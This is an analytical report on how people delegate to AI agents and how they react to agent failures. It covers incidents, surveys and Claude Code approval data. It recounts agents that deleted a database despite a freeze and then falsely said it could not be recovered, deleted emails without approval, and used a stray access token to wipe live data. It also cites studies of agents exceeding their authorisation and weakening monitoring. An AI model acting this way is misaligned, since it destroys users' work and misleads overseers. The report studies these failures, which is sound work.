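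Jeffrey Tumlin, San Francisco's former transport chief, has long questioned the companies' safety reports and argues that extra traffic from robotaxis creates conditions for more crashes. Empty driving gives this objection weight. If 48% of miles carry no passenger, an 82% reduction per mile becomes a reduction of about 65% per mile with a passenger aboard (0.18 / 0.52 ≈ 0.35). The 65% figure is fairer for comparing robotaxis with people driving their own cars, but less so for comparing them with human taxi drivers, who also drive empty between fares.

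Even after these adjustments, the evidence suggests that Waymo's cars are much safer than human-driven cars on ordinary streets, but most Americans believe the opposite. Acting on that belief adds very little risk for any one person. The average Waymo ride in California is 4.25 miles, and the ordinary death rate implies about one death per 24 million trips of that length. Even a robotaxi that never killed anyone could reduce a passenger's risk by no more than that, so passengers can reasonably choose based on price, waiting time and comfort.

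The stakes are larger for the public as a whole. Uber and Lyft provide roughly 25 to 27 million trips a month in California. If those trips averaged 4.25 miles and had the ordinary death rate, they would involve about 13 deaths a year and many more injuries. If robotaxis are as safe as Waymo reports, they could prevent most of these. If a crash delayed their spread for years, the delay could therefore cause more deaths than the crash itself, even if no individual passenger made a serious mistake by avoiding them.

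## Publicised AI agent accidents and the polls around them

A regulator can take a failing robotaxi off the road for everyone, but after an accident with a software agent, each user usually decides whether to keep delegating. Since mid-2025, several people have publicly described how an agent destroyed their data, and a few have also said what they did next. Pollsters have surveyed much larger groups about agents, but have rarely tied the answers to a particular accident.

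### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology investor and founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an agent from the coding platform Replit. He was "vibe coding", which means describing the software in ordinary language and letting the agent write it. According to SaaStr's published account, the agent could reach the live database because Replit then used one database for both development and real data. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. On the ninth day the agent deleted the database anyway, with its records on 1,206 executives and nearly as many companies.

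The agent then told Lemkin, wrongly, that nobody could recover the data. "I will never trust Replit again," Lemkin wrote, according to the technology site 80 Level. The database was back the next day. On 22 July, four days after the deletion, Lemkin announced that he had started using Replit again, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*.

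Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive had announced separate databases for development and live data, an easier way to restore lost work, and a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. SFist (2025) reports that Lemkin spoke of "mega improvements". Someone who goes back to an agent after a fix like this may still take the failure seriously. If the agent can only reach a test copy, a deletion does much less harm, so the break-even failure rate rises even if the agent is no more reliable than before.

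Lemkin also told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge the agent's statement about the lost data rather than believe it. At the time, SaaStr advised using such tools for prototypes and non-critical apps and keeping traditional methods for anything the business depended on.

That caution didn't last. By late 2025 Lemkin had built more than ten live apps with Replit's agent, and people had used them over 750,000 times, according to SaaStr (2025). In 2026 SaaStr was running with three people and more than 21 agents, including one built on Replit that sends marketing campaigns by itself. SaaStr now advises companies to review everything a new agent produces for 30 days, and to correct the process behind each bad result, before relying on the agent.

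How much a 30-day review proves depends on the task. If an agent writes ten emails a day and none of the 300 is bad, a user who began with no idea of the failure rate should expect about one in 300 later emails to be bad. That rate may be acceptable for marketing emails, but it would be far too high for an agent that can delete a customer database. A month of reading emails also might never reveal that kind of failure.

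Lemkin is also not a neutral witness. He presented his results at Replit, and Replit's executives came to SaaStr's 2026 conference. His return to the product is well documented because he writes about software companies as part of his business.

### An inbox and a car rental platform

Summer Yue directs alignment work, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, at Meta's Superintelligence Labs. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Pochampally and colleagues tested on students, to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so, but it started deleting emails. It didn't stop when she sent it several messages from her phone, and she had to run to the computer it was on. According to Fortune (2026), she was the most talked about person at Meta for a day.

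Yue's explanation, quoted on the programmer Willison's blog, was that her inbox was too large. An agent can process only a limited amount of text at once. When the text exceeds that limit, the software replaces the older part with a summary, a process called compaction. In Yue's case, the summary left out the instruction to wait.

The same workflow had run well for weeks on a small test inbox. Futurism's *Safety Last* reports that Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake" and said those weeks had made her overconfident. The mistake was partly complacency and partly faulty inference. If an inbox's size triggers the failure, even many successes on a small inbox are weak evidence about a large one.

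After Yue shut the agent down, it replied that it had saved to its memory a rule about asking for approval, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. That rule may be better placed than the first one, but it is still only an instruction. Access that let the agent read emails but not delete them would have been safer. It is unclear whether Yue let the agent back into her real inbox.

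The third accident affected people who had delegated nothing to an agent. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), an article for IBM, reports that on 24 April 2026 Jeremy Crane, the founder of the car rental platform PocketOS, had given a routine task to an agent from the coding software company Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing, when it found that a login credential didn't match.

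The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. The token gave full control over the hosting account. The volume had the same name in the test and live systems, and Railway's interface asked for no confirmation. Nine seconds later the live database and its backups were gone, and rental companies had lost their reservation records.

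Crane had written explicit safety rules into the project's configuration. After the deletion, he spent 30 hours working to restore service before he described the accident on X. Railway recovered the data from separate disaster backups and changed the interface to delay deletions, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Railway also said it was working with Crane on further improvements. Crane told IBM that companies' security procedures were built around humans and weren't ready for computers that make split-second decisions. It is not clear whether he later gave agents narrower permissions or stopped using them for this kind of work.

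In all three accidents, the user had told the agent not to do something but had left it able to do so. Users in the survey by Mittal and colleagues most often responded to a failure by rewriting their instructions, which would have been a poor remedy here. The PocketOS accident was harder to prevent than the other two because Crane had not knowingly given the agent access to live data. He would have had to find the stray token himself or use a hosting company that limited what each token could do.

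### The television series that no agent deleted

On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had wiped a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. Its unnamed sources said the production company had given the agent access to the server holding the edited episodes, and that hundreds of days of work were lost. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), published that day by the Swedish news site Omni, reported that the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a technical breakdown and said it knew nothing about AI being involved.

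*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 then investigated and blamed human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved. The raw footage survived, so editors are cutting the season again, and the premiere has moved to 2027. TV4 may know more than the newspaper's sources, but it has a reputation to protect. This isn't an established agent accident, and nobody can say what permissions the supposed agent had.

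The story still spread widely. Omni's headline presented the deletion by an AI agent as fact, while Euronews phrased its headline as a question, *Did an AI agent delete an entire season of a Swedish reality show?* (2026). A day later, Tom's Hardware still named the agent in its headline, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, although the article included TV4's denial. People who saw only the headlines may have counted this as another AI agent accident, which was easy to believe after the Replit and PocketOS incidents.

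### Who tells the public about an accident

These cases can't show how often agents destroy data, because nobody knows how many similar tasks ended well or how many similar accidents went unreported. They are equally weak evidence of how people react, because Yue and Lemkin aren't typical users. Yue works on AI safety at a large AI company, and Lemkin has an audience, with his post about the deletion drawing almost 2.5 million views.

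People with a professional interest in agents are probably more likely to write about an accident and more likely to keep using agents afterwards. Suppose 1,000 people lose data to an agent and 700 of them stop using agents. If one in 100 of those who continue posts about it, and only one in 700 of those who stop, the public will see four stories, three of them by people who continued. The bias could also run the other way, because people who stop in anger may be more likely to post.

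Of the three established accidents, only Lemkin's has a public record of what the person did over the following year. It shows that an immediate reaction can be misleading, since his "never" lasted four days. He may still have meant it, because he wrote that agents were incredibly powerful but could not be trusted, and a person can believe that and still use one every day, as long as the results are worth the checking.

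### Invented citations in court

Lawyers have had a longer series of failures, though with chatbots rather than agents. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case against an airline, two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered yes. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. News organisations around the world covered the case, so if lawyers as a profession could learn from one salient failure to check chatbot output, they should have learned from this one.

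Courts kept receiving similar filings. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court dealt with AI-invented material. In May 2025 it held 120 decisions: 10 from 2023, 37 from 2024 and 73 from the first five months of 2025. By November it held more than 500.

The share of lawyers using AI also grew, from 11% in 2023 to 30% in 2024 in the American Bar Association's surveys. That is about a 2.7-fold rise, compared with a 3.7-fold rise in the decisions in the database. Because there were only ten decisions in the first year, the difference could be chance, and growth in use might explain nearly all of the early increase in decisions.

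Charlotin's database gained about 380 decisions in the six months to November 2025, ten times as many as it had for the whole of 2024. Growth in the number of lawyers using AI can't explain all of that increase, because even if every lawyer had started using it, the share would only have risen from 30% to 100%, a little over threefold. Each lawyer may also have used AI for more filings. Judges and opposing lawyers had learned to look for invented cases, and the database had become better known, so more decisions reached it, including older ones. Many of the filings came from people representing themselves, who had no reason to have heard of *Mata*.

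The count doesn't prove that lawyers failed to learn. Thousands may have started checking citations after reading about *Mata*, and they would never appear in the database. Measuring learning would require the yearly share of AI-assisted filings that contain invented cases, and the number of people who cited invented cases twice.

Using a chatbot for legal research can be sensible, but a lawyer who files the result without checking it is over-delegating. Looking up a citation takes perhaps two minutes, which costs $10 at $300 an hour. Against a $5,000 fine, checking is worth it if there is more than a 0.2% chance that the citation is invented and somebody notices, even before counting the damage to the client and to the lawyer's reputation.

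### The November 2026 outages

In November 2026 a series of computer failures affected far more people than any of these accidents. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) lists a nationwide halt to US flights, days without some Microsoft services, and failures at Apple, United Airlines, several banks and the National Security Agency (NSA). *Is it AI?* (Nissen, 2026) noted that companies had released few details by 17 November.

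Officials gave different explanations for the failures. Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security secretary, told Fox News that he believed superintelligence was behind them (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*). On 17 November Mullin also told reporters that organisations were putting new technology on top of very old computer systems, and that he was 98% certain there had been no cyberattack.

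The best-supported account, which is less dramatic, is that rushed security fixes went wrong. AI models now find software flaws very quickly, and staff hurry to fix them before attackers can use them. Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the failures at the banks and the NSA to such botched fixes. Bank of America alone had 3,000 of its own staff and 1,000 hired contractors repairing flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

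It is unclear how much anyone had delegated. If an AI only found the flaws and people wrote, approved and installed the fixes, no agent exceeded its authority or failed at its task. If people approved AI-recommended fixes without knowing which other systems the fixes would affect, the failures would be closer to over-delegation. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a fix sees the recommendation but not the systems the fix affects. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance disagreed that this was a failure of implementation. He compared it to closing a bridge to mend a crack, which is disruptive but better than a collapse.

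These outages would be a weak reason to stop letting an agent book travel. Keeping some cash at hand would be a more reasonable response. But "AI caused the outages" is a much shorter story than the one about fixes, and a poll taken that week would have measured people's reaction to whichever version they had heard.

### What people say they would do after a mistake

Blackbox's *The Delegation Contract* reports a survey of 1,050 consumers in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan, who imagined that an agent had made a costly mistake, such as booking a non-refundable hotel for the wrong date. Only 14% said they would stop using it. Another 55% said they would keep it for non-financial tasks, and 31% said they would keep using it for everything and treat the mistake as their own.

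The answers fit the pattern in the user studies, where people more often limited what an agent could do than stopped using it. They deserve caution, partly because the mistake was hypothetical and nobody had lost money. Sumsub, which sells identity checks, also commissioned the survey, and one headline finding was that 78% would trust an agent more if it were verified. The sample seems to have been unusually receptive too, since Blackbox classed only 24 of the 1,050 people as sceptics. In a population with more sceptics, more people would probably stop using an agent after a mistake.

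The answer options may also have affected the result. Respondents could stop the agent from handling money or let it carry on, but they couldn't choose to let it pick a hotel and then approve the payment themselves. That might have been the most popular answer, because elsewhere in the survey 77% wanted a human to approve an agent's actions and 47% wanted to approve every financial transaction themselves. If so, the 55% overstates how many people would stop delegating purchases altogether.

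The preference for an approval step doesn't depend on who runs the survey. *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world by the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, found that about eight in ten preferred an AI that asks before acting when the stakes are high, even if that makes it slower. A clear majority in both surveys wanted an approval step without having suffered an accident, which leaves less room for an accident to change their minds.

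EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 18,000 people in 23 markets. In the previous six months, 16% had used AI that acted on their behalf without human intervention. 10% had used it to buy products, and 11% to manage finances and banking. Overall use of AI that acts for people was 24% in the markets where people use AI most and 11% in the most hesitant markets.

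These numbers may be too high. A respondent could count an ordinary automatic payment or a repeat grocery order as AI acting on their behalf. In the same EY survey, 9% said they had used a self-driving vehicle or taxi in the previous six months, while Pew found that only 5% of Americans had ever ridden in a driverless car. EY also surveyed other countries, which may explain part of the gap, but some people probably counted a car that only helps with steering. The Collective Intelligence Project found almost no delegation of financial tasks.

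Businesses delegate more. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) describes a survey of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries, commissioned by the software company SAS. Nearly 90% said agents played some part in decisions at their organisation, but only 66% trusted agents, compared with about three quarters who trusted generative AI more broadly. Their most common reason for overriding an AI's decision was an inadequate explanation, which they cited more than twice as often as a wrong answer. Visible errors may therefore account for only a small share of overrides, although a manager who gets no explanation may also be unable to tell whether the answer is wrong.

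### Whether national opinion moved

Two American surveys that repeat their questions allow a comparison over time.

| Survey | Answer | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% |
| Gallup | Trust businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly | 31% (2025) | 27% |
| Gallup | AI will reduce the number of US jobs over ten years | 73% (2025) | 79% |
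| Rutgers | Confident that AI will act in the public interest | about 46% (late 2024) | 46% |
| Rutgers | Angry about AI | 19% (late 2024) | 30% |
| Rutgers | Have used at least one major AI tool | 50% (late 2024) | 72% |

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) is the source of the first three rows. The cooling came in the year of the Yue and PocketOS accidents, but other results make it unlikely that accidents were the main cause. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of people who thought AI was worse than humans at driving a car fell by 7 points, and the shares for financial and medical advice fell by 6 and 5 points. If people had turned against AI because it kept failing, those shares should have risen. Gallup doesn't give 2025 figures for these questions, so the shares could have fallen further by 2025 and then risen by 2026.

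Concern about jobs is a more plausible explanation for the shift in opinion than agent accidents. Among adults under 30, the share who expected AI to reduce jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year, and the share who thought it did more harm than good rose from 36% to 47%. An AI that did its tasks perfectly could increase both figures by threatening more jobs.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports flat overall confidence in AI, but confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. An agent that deletes a database should alarm both parties, so this reversal almost certainly has political causes. It also shows how the average could stay flat even if an accident changed many people's minds in opposite directions. Rutgers researchers questioned 5,154 adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026 through a non-random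 online panel, so small differences between its surveys mean little.

Neither survey asked people which tasks they hand to an agent. The Rutgers survey came closest, finding that fewer than one in ten people would let AI make the final decision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. But institutions make those decisions about people, and someone who opposes an AI deciding on their loan could still let one book their holidays.

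No published poll appears to isolate the effect of any of these accidents, of the November outages, or of AI companies' disclosures in 2026 that agents had got out of test environments. The Rutgers survey ended more than three months before the outages, and Gallup's compares whole years, so it can't separate the effect of an accident from that of other AI news. Tapiro and colleagues were luckier in 2018, when a survey with the right questions was already running.

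Even well-timed polls might miss the effect of an accident, because so few people use agents. EY found that 16% of people have let AI act for them. If an accident in the news made 14% of those users stop, the share who told Blackbox they would quit after their own agent made a mistake, the share of users would drop from 16% to just under 14%. Two polls of 1,000 people each would probably miss that drop, because the margin of error on the difference between them is about 3 points. A pollster would need about 4,000 people in each poll to have a good chance of detecting it.

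## Usage records of how closely people supervise coding agents

Usage records from coding agents are more direct evidence of delegation than polls, which depend on people describing their own behaviour accurately. The software can log each permission request and each time a user stops the agent. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has published some of the most detailed figures.

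### More freedom and more interruptions

In early 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could switch on full auto-approve. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of them, and that the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops.

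Anthropic interprets this as a change in when people check on the agent, but not necessarily a decrease in how much they check. A new user who approves each step rarely needs to interrupt, because the agent is already waiting for permission. An experienced user lets the agent run and interrupts when something goes wrong.

The figures could also reflect growing complacency, which laboratory experiments found in people supervising automation. Experienced users may have stopped looking at individual actions, and may interrupt more only because they give the agent harder tasks, a possibility Anthropic acknowledges. The move to auto-approve could explain the whole rise in interruptions only if people interrupted far more often in that mode. If interruption rates within each mode never changed and sessions in both modes had equally many turns, users would have to interrupt 1% of turns with manual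 approval and 21% with auto-approve (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%, and 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%). A gap that large is possible, but harder tasks probably explain part of the rise.

People mostly interrupt for reasons unrelated to safety. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, hanging or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the five common reasons Anthropic lists. Someone who notices that an agent is stuck can still miss it deleting the wrong file.

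Differences in who keeps using the agent also affect the comparison between new and experienced users. Anthropic counted only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the study's publication in February had averaged about five a day. Such people may have wanted more automation from the start, and the experienced group excludes anyone who quit early after a bad failure.

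Some open-source developers have handed more work to coding agents while continuing to check it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The share of sessions in which agents wrote more than 99% of the code that developers kept rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Over the same period, Claude Code users interrupted the agent at a stable rate. They objected to its work after about 46% of prompts, whether it wrote all the code or only some.

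These developers' checks still missed security flaws. Code from sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything introduced 0.47 flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when the developer and agent wrote it together.

### Whether agents could handle more freedom

Anthropic argues that agents could handle more autonomy than users grant them, and calls the gap a "deployment overhang". METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In practice, the typical Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in 1,000 lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic cautions that these numbers aren't directly comparable, because METR's figure is the time a person would need, and an agent may do the same work much faster.

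The longest turns provide better evidence. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45, without jumping when new models came out. That suggests users were gradually making more use of abilities the agent already had. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Results evidently got better despite fewer interventions, though the models and the employees' skill with them may both have improved in those months.

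A 50% success rate on such tasks is not enough by itself to justify leaving an agent alone. Suppose delegation saves 300 minutes. If a failure wastes only the few minutes it takes to notice, a 50% success rate is excellent. If a failure destroys 2,000 minutes of work, the break-even failure rate is 300/2,000, or 15%, and an agent that fails half the time is far too risky. The overhang is therefore most plausible for work that users can easily undo. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible, but at that rate an agent that takes 100 actions will take nearly one irreversible action on average.

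### Prompts people approve and plans they reject

By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission prompts off, so the 97% comes from people who had left at least some on.

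Most commands are harmless and an attentive user would approve them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. At a 3% rejection rate, someone who sees 50 prompts still turns down one or two. Users may also reject a plan because they want a different design, without having spotted any danger. Still, the contrast between plans and commands suggests that people pay more attention when an agent offers a meaningful choice than when it asks to run the next command.

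In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without an approval prompt. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python. Such a rule permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. A user could therefore believe they had approved only routine steps when they had delegated far more.

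People who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions carefully. In the survey of 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing the code may not reveal that the agent read a file or deleted a record. Only 20% of developers logged or audited the agent's actions.

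Coding agents take so many actions that approving each one is hard to sustain. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues) analysed 13 million sessions from June 2026 with GitHub Copilot, another coding agent. The sessions averaged about 58 calls to the underlying model, nearly all paired with an action. Many actions, such as reading a file, need no permission, but a developer who had to approve every one would face dozens of decisions per session.

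### A dangerous command among routine ones

To find out whether people read permission prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester chose. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not that it was about approvals.

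Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, but part of the drop could be because people who click quickly may get through more prompts, which would make them overrepresented among those who saw the command late.

Testers were probably less careful than they would be at work, because they had a paid task to finish and would have lost nothing if a database were deleted. Developers protecting their own files might refuse far more often. But people who know they are being evaluated often take extra care, and the command was openly dangerous, while a real one may look routine. The experiment is good evidence that a prompt can fail to make people look, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of how many dangerous commands developers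 stop in real projects.

Anthropic ran the study to support replacing manual approval with "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 of the commands it allowed, so requiring approval from both a tester and auto mode would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

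The company also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. The percentages also don't reflect how often the system flagged each kind of session, so we can't tell from them which mode causes more harm overall.

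Anthropic was more cautious in an earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. At the time, users approved 93% of prompts, and the checker had missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent tried to take a dangerous action that went beyond its instructions. The article describes auto mode as a large improvement for people who had switched prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) agrees that constant requests for approval don't produce safe behaviour. Willison also notes that auto mode let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results.

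### When the vendor changes the default

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. People who had already set a different default kept it, and companies on the Enterprise plan still had to opt in. In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar option called Auto-review, which uses a separate model to decide whether a risky action should run.

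When the default changed, a user who never opened the settings went from approving actions by hand on 13 August to leaving them to an AI checker the next day, perhaps with no change in their trust in the agent. A rise in unattended work after that date would therefore be weak evidence that people trust agents more. Under the old default, newcomers who wanted auto-approve first had to find it, so part of the rise from 20% to over 40% may come from people learning how to configure the product.

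An accident can also affect other users when a company changes its product's defaults in response. After Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, the company separated test data from live data, which protected customers who had never heard of the deletion. If a company instead required more approvals by default, thousands of people could delegate less even if the accident hadn't frightened them.

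Researchers could use the August change to measure how much defaults matter. If few people chose auto-approve in earlier months but nearly everyone stayed in auto mode after the change, most users probably had no strong preference. The share who switched back to manual approval would be a better measure of distrust than the share who had it before the change.

### How often agents exceed their authority

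Whether auto-approve amounts to over-delegation depends on how often agents go wrong. Researchers at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and UNC-Chapel Hill tested this in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). They gave 286 tasks to four models running in three kinds of agent software, each at two levels of reasoning effort. In 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, the agent did something the user had not authorised. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the set-up. In one run, the user asked for a sales target stored in the agent's workspace, and the agent searched outside the workspace and read a private finance file.

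More reasoning made almost no difference to how often agents overstepped (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high). Even when they completed the task, they overstepped in 19.1% of runs.

Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep on one, but that would be true only if ordinary tasks resembled those in their test. They started from 44 documented cases of overstepping and built a temptation into every task, such as a vague instruction or a shortcut around a slow procedure. If, hypothetically, only one ordinary task in 50 contained such a temptation, the rate would be about 0.4%. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), another recent test, warns that it doesn't estimate how common the problem is in ordinary use.

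The tasks also differed from everyday coding, since only 32 of the 286 involved software and 118 contained text planted by a malicious third party. The planted text doesn't explain the high rate, because in matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than with planted text (17.6%). The test may have missed some overstepping, because it counted only actions specified in advance and stopped runs after about five minutes. Rates are also high in coding tests. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of cases on file management tasks.

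Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs when they consulted the user before finishing and in 21.6% when they didn't. Asking may have prevented some of the overstepping, or the tasks that led agents to ask may have been safer in other ways. It is unclear how often agents ask in ordinary use. Anthropic's February study found that Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it. In the logs from open-source developers, Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted more often than Claude Code asked, and that it asked questions in only about 3% of turns.

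Real sessions are a better guide to the losses users face. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used an AI model to analyse 20,574 sessions with coding agents, some of them from the same collection of open-source logs. They found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent did. The agent went beyond the request in 10.2% of these episodes, or about eight times per 100 sessions. It broke an explicit instruction in 38.3%, although many of those instructions were about matters like coding style.

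In about 90% of episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, or roughly one per 1,900 sessions. If developers lost 2,000 minutes to each of those, the average loss would be about one minute per session, and most sessions could easily save more time than that.

That estimate could be far too low for unattended agents. The developers were supervising, and 91% of the corrections visible in the logs happened only after a developer objected. If supervision prevented nine in ten lasting failures, an agent working alone would waste about ten minutes per session. The logs also exclude failures that nobody noticed or that developers fixed without comment. The count of 11 is also uncertain, because the AI model's severity ratings matched those of human experts only 64% of the time. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, another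 analysis of real sessions, found that agents seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of sessions from the open-source logs.

Even so, hurried approval probably protects developers very little. Suppose a prompt takes five seconds, the user stops 13.6% of dangerous commands, and each one that gets through wastes 2,000 minutes. Prompts would save more time than they take only if more than about one in 3,300 were for a dangerous command. With ten prompts per session, the 11 lasting failures would amount to about one per 19,000 prompts. At that rate, approving each action would take more time than it saved unless developers had already stopped most of the dangerous commands, or the typical loss was about six times larger.

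### Before and after an accident

No published study appears to compare how people used agents before and after a publicised accident. Use has grown over a period that included several such accidents. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports on research by OpenAI and three universities into organisations outside OpenAI. Among those organisations' active users of ChatGPT and Codex, the share using Codex rose from just above 0% in August 2025 to around 17% in June 2026. An accident could still have slowed this growth or made existing users more careful.

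The closest evidence comes from the survey of developers. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about incidents evidently doesn't guarantee careful approval, but it is unlikely to cause carelessness. Developers who follow AI news may be more enthusiastic about agents. The survey also did not record how the same people behaved before they heard of an incident.

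Existing logs could be used to study whether people supervise coding agents differently after a failure. Anthropic has analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, a period that includes an AI agent's deletion of Summer Yue's emails. Outside researchers could start with *AgentLogs* (2026), a public collection of 635,886 sessions in which agents worked on GitHub projects. Its logs contain each request and the agent's actions, so researchers could check whether developers gave agents smaller tasks or stricter instructions after an accident.

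A useful analysis would follow the same people for several weeks before and after an accident became public. It would record how many tasks they delegated, whether they used auto-approve, what access they gave the agent and how often they interrupted it. It would need to keep people who stopped using the agent and count them as delegating zero tasks. Researchers would also need to exclude periods when the company changed its defaults or released a new model.

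A simple comparison of before and after would still mislead, because auto-approve rises with experience anyway. Researchers could compare people for whom the accident was highly relevant, such as those whose agents could reach a live database, with similar users whose agents could not:

effect = (change among the more exposed) − (change among the less exposed)

If auto-approve fell from 40% to 36% of sessions in the more exposed group and rose from 40% to 41% in the less exposed group, the estimated effect would be a drop of 5 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the accident. Researchers could check whether their trends matched in the months before it. If the news also frightened the less exposed group, the estimate would be too small. A short survey asking who had heard of the accident would help detect that.

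Researchers could use the same logs to study how people react when their own agents fail. They could match each user whose agent deleted something important with a similar user whose agent did not, and follow both for a year. Unlike the surveys of experienced users, such a study would include people who quit, and it could measure whether caution lasts for days or months.
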